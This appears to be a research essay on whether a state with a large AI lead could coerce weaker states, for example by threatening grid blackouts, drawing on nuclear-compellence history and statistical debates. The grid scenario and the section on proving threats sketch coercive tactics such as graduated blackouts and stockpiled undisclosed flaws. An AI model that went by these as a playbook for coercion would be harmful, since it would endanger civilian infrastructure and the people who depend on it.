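A state far ahead in AI might be able to threaten to black out a neighbour's cities or disable its air defences unless the neighbour hands over a port or leaves an alliance. Strategists would call this blackmail, or compellence for gain. It is much worse than being unable to buy advanced chips, which makes a country fall behind but is not an attack. The closest historical test is the four years when only one country had nuclear weapons.

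### What the American monopoly won

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. President Harry Truman expected this monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, tried to use it at a London reception in September 1945, when he told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov joked back and let the Americans know that the bomb would win them no concessions. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Hiroshima at first hardened Soviet policy, according to Times Higher Education's review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

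In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that could punish any country that built nuclear weapons, with no veto for the great powers. The Soviet government offered instead to ban and destroy all atomic bombs within three months, without inspections. Neither side accepted the other's plan, and Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb. Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran that year by threatening to drop the bomb. But *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) points out that he never made such a threat.

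The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in June 1948 either. Truman sent three squadrons of B-29s, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to England. The blockade lasted until May 1949, by which time an airlift had made it pointless. The bombers may have helped deter an attack on the airlift, but they did not compel the Soviet Union to reopen the roads.

The United States made its clearest gains from an ally, Britain. During the war Britain had secured half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and a veto over any American use of the bomb. In December 1947 it gave up the veto and let the United States have more of the ore, in return for a promise of technical help with peaceful atomic energy. The United States could drive a hard bargain without threatening to bomb Britain, because Britain relied on American money and protection.

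The United States gained little from the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, partly because it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests it was also because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable unless Americans saw it as self-defence. These limits would constrain a state leading in AI less, because it could copy a cyber weapon in seconds and might be able to do serious damage without killing many people.

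### Sechser and Fuhrmann against Kroenig

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies with apparently opposite conclusions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argued that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence", while Matthew Kroenig argued that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis.

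Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 threats of force from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change something. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the threatening state had to use force. Perkovich, reviewing their later book, reports that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. Nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. In a separate set of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%.

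The 20% figure comes from only ten successes in about fifty threats. Three of the ten are the same event, Serbia's withdrawal of heavy guns from Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. In samples of this size, a gap of 12 percentage points would appear by chance about one time in ten. The data are therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons give no large advantage in compellence than that they are a handicap.

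Kroenig extends the critical risk formula, arguing that a larger arsenal reduces a state's losses in a nuclear war. His data cover 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 observations. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he finds that the state with the larger arsenal is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

Each side attacked the other's data in an online exchange. Kroenig (2013) called his opponents' results "bizarre", because some of their statistical models implied that military weakness helps a state to coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that scholars had known for decades that powerful states often fail at coercion. They also described four problems with Kroenig's data:

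- **Double counting.** The Cuban crisis appears once as an American victory and again as a Soviet defeat.
- **Missing alliances.** The Soviet Union came out ahead in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Kroenig also compares the Soviet arsenal with the British and French ones alone, which turns a case against his theory into four observations for it. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.
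- **Data errors.** The data contain dozens of mistakes, including in a variable that Kroenig needed to work out how precise his results were. Correcting that variable weakened his main findings statistically but did not overturn them.
- **Crises without a demand.** In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow.

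These are serious objections to Kroenig's numbers, but the two studies also address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann examine whether states with nuclear weapons get what they demand, while Kroenig examines whether having more of them helps a state prevail. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* suggests that superiority matters earlier, when leaders decide whether to make a threat. None of the 49 threats it counts by nuclear states from 1945 to 2001 was against a state with more nuclear weapons. But the count leaves out the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, which Sechser and Fuhrmann discuss as a failed attempt at nuclear coercion by the weaker side.

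Most cases in both datasets involved no nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) covers only demands backed by a nuclear threat and identifies ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to what the target knew beforehand. A government usually knows that its opponent has nuclear weapons, and it will avoid a crisis if it isn't prepared to face them. The governments that do enter a crisis are therefore determined, so a large arsenal doesn't predict who will win. Japan couldn't make that choice because it didn't know about the bomb when it went to war. An advantage in destructive power should count for more when a new weapon comes as a surprise.

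The first time it revealed a new capability, an AI leader would probably be in the same position as the United States in 1945, and after that in the more usual position. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin find that superiority helps in crises between states with similar arsenals, but not in crises between very unequal ones. A far weaker state will normally give way before a crisis begins, unless giving way would also threaten its existence, so one that stays is probably willing to take great risks.

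Statistics on so few cases can't settle the question, so Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, examined the records of four crises that supporters of superiority often cite. They conclude that the leaders in those crises found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. Leaders have reasons to play down threats they made, so these records are imperfect evidence, but they don't support the idea that an American president with more warheads felt free to push harder.

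### What might be different about AI

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear blackmail tends to fail. A nuclear strike is a poor way to get most of what states demand, such as land or a change of policy. Carrying out the threat would bring severe sanctions, drive away allies, and encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. And the target usually cares more about the dispute than the attacker does, because it is defending something it already has.

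AI could weaken the first two reasons. An attacker could choose a target that fits the demand, for instance by closing the port it wants to control. It could cause an hour-long blackout, then allow time for talks before causing a day-long one. It could deny responsibility in public while making its demand in private, so the victim could give in without humiliation. Cyberattacks carry no taboo comparable to the one on nuclear weapons, and states already use them routinely. The attacker might also disable the victim's radars and communications first, leaving it unable to fight back.

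Better software would not remove the third reason, because it would not make a distant port matter more to the country trying to take it. Borghard (2021), in *Strategies of Coercion are Effective*, argues that American coercion often fails because Washington overlooks how much more the target cares about the outcome.

Several writers have predicted that a lead in AI would bring great coercive power, or have recommended using such a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wanted the United States to promise not to use superintelligence offensively, and to share its peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own. In a 2025 RAND paper on the security problems of artificial general intelligence, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd warned of a "splendid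 first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, and its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same terms than to compete. Amodei's purpose is to protect and spread democracy, not to seize territory. But he calls military superiority a stick and the benefits a carrot, and a country outside the coalition would face both. Even if it trusted the present members, it would have to consider what their next governments might ask for.

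In his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei pays more attention to abuse. He still wants democracies to use AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but with limits, because a democratic government could also turn mass surveillance or autonomous weapons on its own people.

James Fearon doubts that even a large lead would let a state coerce a nuclear-armed rival. In the same collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Kreps and colleagues discuss this mainly as a reason a frightened state might attack. False beliefs could also help a blackmailer, since a government might give in to a capability that did not exist, though the bluff would work only until a target asked for proof.

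### Proving a threat can spoil it

If a blackmailer proves that it can break into a power company's network, the company will look for the way in and close it.

In July 2026 Anthropic described a similar capability in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a method of signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, cuts the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

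HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it. If banks had been using HAWK, a hostile state that found the flaw could have threatened to forge their payment orders. But the threat would have weakened as the banks switched to another method, and a detailed demonstration of the flaw would have shown them exactly what to replace.

A blackmailer has two ways around this problem. First, it can show the effect without revealing the method, for example by switching off one substation. The victim then has to work out how it was done, and owners of power stations take far longer to replace equipment than HAWK's designers took to withdraw a proposal. Second, it can collect many flaws and reveal only one. AI makes this much more practical, because a model that finds one flaw can keep looking for others.

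The victim can use the same kind of model to search for flaws. Suppose the blackmailer knows of 20 flaws, any of which would be enough for an attack, and the victim has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. On average two remain, and the chance that at least one remains is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the victim's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99%, the chance that at least one remains falls to 18%. A victim whose AI is nearly as good as the blackmailer's may therefore still be exposed, and it needs ways to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

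Truman faced a similar problem in Korea after China intervened in late 1950. According to the historian Stanley Weintraub, as cited in American Foreign Relations, Truman feared that the bomb would lose credibility as a deterrent if he used it without decisive results. A cyberattack that cut power for only a few hours would carry the same risk.

### Goliath's curse

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation, since a government that gives in may look like an easy target for the next demand. The problem is worse when the challenger is very strong, because little would stop it from making another demand.

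A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a demand would cost the target 10, while refusing would cost it 30 in damage but end the matter. If there is a probability *r* that each concession leads to another demand of the same size, conceding costs

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 20%, the target's loss from conceding is 12.5, so it should concede. If *r* rises to 80% while the demand and the damage stay the same, that loss rises to 50 and the target should refuse.

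The challenger could solve this by asking for less or by compensating the target with more than 20. But it has to know how worried the target is. If it thinks the target puts *r* at 50%, it will expect the target to lose only 20 by conceding and will offer nothing. Sechser argues that military strength makes such misjudgements more likely.

In October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish islands, a naval base and land near Leningrad, and offered Finland a larger area elsewhere in exchange. Finland refused, lost the war that followed and ceded about a tenth of its territory, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let Soviet troops in without a fight, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in the summer of 1940.

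Supporters of coercion by an AI leader could reply that AI would help it avoid this mistake. The leader could read a government's private messages, estimate how much pressure it would bear, and adjust the demand. It could also offer something in return, since a country with very advanced AI might have medicines and technology it could easily spare. Both would help with misjudgement, but neither would credibly assure the victim of the leader's restraint. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) points out that coercion needs this assurance too. Reading the victim's messages would also give the victim good reason to fear what the leader will do next.

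### Nuclear weapons, allies, imitation and occupation

Some weaker states could answer an AI threat with a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, as in Fearon's example of North Korea, but they are less clearly useful against a demand backed by small cyberattacks. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a day without electricity. The leading state could keep each attack below the level at which nuclear retaliation would be believable, although neither side would know exactly where that level was.

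Other states rely on allies. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5, but it has not said how serious the attack would have to be. If nobody admits to an attack, nervous allies have a reason to wait for more evidence. Relying on an ally is also a problem if that ally is the AI leader. According to Perkovich, Paul Bracken argued in 2017 that nuclear states might now use their weapons to pressure friends as well as enemies. Britain's concessions in 1947 are a mild example. A country that relied on its protector's AI to defend its networks would find it hard to refuse the protector's requests.

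A lead also tends to shrink. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a 1949 American intelligence report that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Some senior officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly had ended, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. A state that overestimated its lead in AI might threaten a country that could hit back.

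The leader might keep its advantage if AI doesn't spread widely. Asterisk presents nuclear weapons as a counterexample to the usual view that powerful technologies inevitably spread, since the Soviet Union caught up quickly but few countries followed it. AI models have spread much faster than bombs, and open ones are only months behind the best, but a weaker state also needs the chips and skilled people to use them. Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction and undermine societies from within. If so, a weak country might gain new ways to hurt a strong one, though it would also have more enemies of its own.

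Finally, a state that wants territory has to hold it after seizing it. A common rule of thumb for pacifying a hostile population is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so a district of 500,000 people would need 10,000. Drones and automated surveillance could reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. They would be less useful for running schools or persuading skilled workers to stay, and the occupier would still have to pay for the district's upkeep.

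*Contra Schelling*, a 2025 article, argues that coercion by a dominant state no longer works as it did in the Cold War, because countries depend on one another in too many ways and too many of them can act independently. This argument is persuasive for a country with many trading partners, but less so for one that buys its electricity, software and weapons from the state threatening it.

### A threat to a power grid

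Suppose a state far ahead in AI wants a smaller neighbour without nuclear weapons to give up a border district that has a port. It threatens to shut down the neighbour's power grid for a week unless the neighbour agrees within ten days.

The leader has to reveal who it is, because the neighbour cannot hand a district to an anonymous hacker. It can still deny everything in public, but the transfer of a port would make the bargain obvious. It also has to convince the neighbour that it can do what it says. Assume that:

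- losing the district would cost the neighbour 20;
- a week without power would cost it 40;
- the leader would carry out the threat with a probability of 80% if the neighbour refused; and
- an attack through a flaw that nobody had fixed would work 90% of the time.

If the leader only claims to have such a weapon, the neighbour might put the chance that it does at 20%. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 40, or about 5.8, so the neighbour should refuse. The leader could remove the doubt by blacking out one city for an hour, but what happens next depends on how many other ways the leader has into the neighbour's systems.

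| What the leader does | Chance the full attack would work | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Only makes the threat | 18% | 5.8 |
| Blacks out one city, after which the neighbour closes some of its ways in | 50% | 16 |
| Blacks out one city and keeps enough other ways in | 90% | 28.8 |
| Does the same but threatens a blackout costing 200 | 90% | 144 |

If the neighbour expected no further demands, it would concede in the last two rows, where refusing costs more than 20. If it thought each concession had a 50% chance of leading to another demand like the first, conceding would cost 40, and it would concede only in the last row.

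The neighbour can also use the ten days to disconnect the grid's control systems from outside networks and prepare crews to work the switches by hand. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand within hours in December 2015, after hackers had cut off about 225,000 customers. The neighbour can send copies of the malicious code to allies and security companies, which would help other countries fix the same flaw. It can also publish the demand, so that the leader suffers diplomatically whether or not it attacks. If these measures cut the damage from a week's blackout to 20, the neighbour loses only 14.4 by refusing, even in the third row.

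If the neighbour refuses and the leader cuts its power, the leader still doesn't have the district. It must keep the power off, send troops or give up. Each week gives engineers more time to restore the supply and allies more time to act. The leader could increase the pressure by destroying large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. But a long blackout in winter would stop water pumps and hospital equipment and could kill thousands of people. Other governments might then treat it as an armed attack, and the threat would lose much of its advantage over a nuclear one.

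The leader would do better to ask for less. The neighbour might lose only 5 by granting a mining contract or a vote at the United Nations. Even with a 50% chance of further demands, it would lose 10 on average by conceding, which is less than it would lose by refusing in the second row. If AI makes blackmail easier, the blackmail may therefore first appear as a series of small, private demands that outsiders would struggle to distinguish from ordinary diplomacy.

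### Advice to weaker states

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. A small state facing blackmail can use the same three approaches, and protection is the most useful because it doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. The state can keep manual controls for power and water, store spare transformers, and practise working without its networks. It can also use the best AI it can get to look for flaws before someone else does. Preble and Ruiz argue that a nuclear power needs a force that can survive and retaliate, not a superior one. By the same reasoning, a small state's power grid has to recover quickly but doesn't have to be impossible to break into.

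A small state will find it harder to threaten retaliation alone. It can agree with allies in advance on how large an attack they would answer together and how they would share evidence about who was responsible. An agreement made in peacetime makes it harder for an ally to use uncertainty as an excuse later. Governments should also decide beforehand which demands they would refuse whatever the consequences, since a small first concession may seem acceptable during a blackout.

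A weaker state can also side with the likely winner. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al., 2025) calls this the "vassal's wager", because the country is betting that a victorious superpower would keep respecting its independence. This may still be the best choice for a country with a dangerous neighbour. The country can improve its odds by bargaining early, while the leader still needs its chipmaking machines, minerals, energy or data centre sites, and by not relying on one foreign supplier for its grid and defences.

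Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Smaller countries would benefit if these standards helped them see a threat coming. But the cartel could also agree on terms for everyone else, so a country that makes something the leaders need should ask to join before they write the rules.
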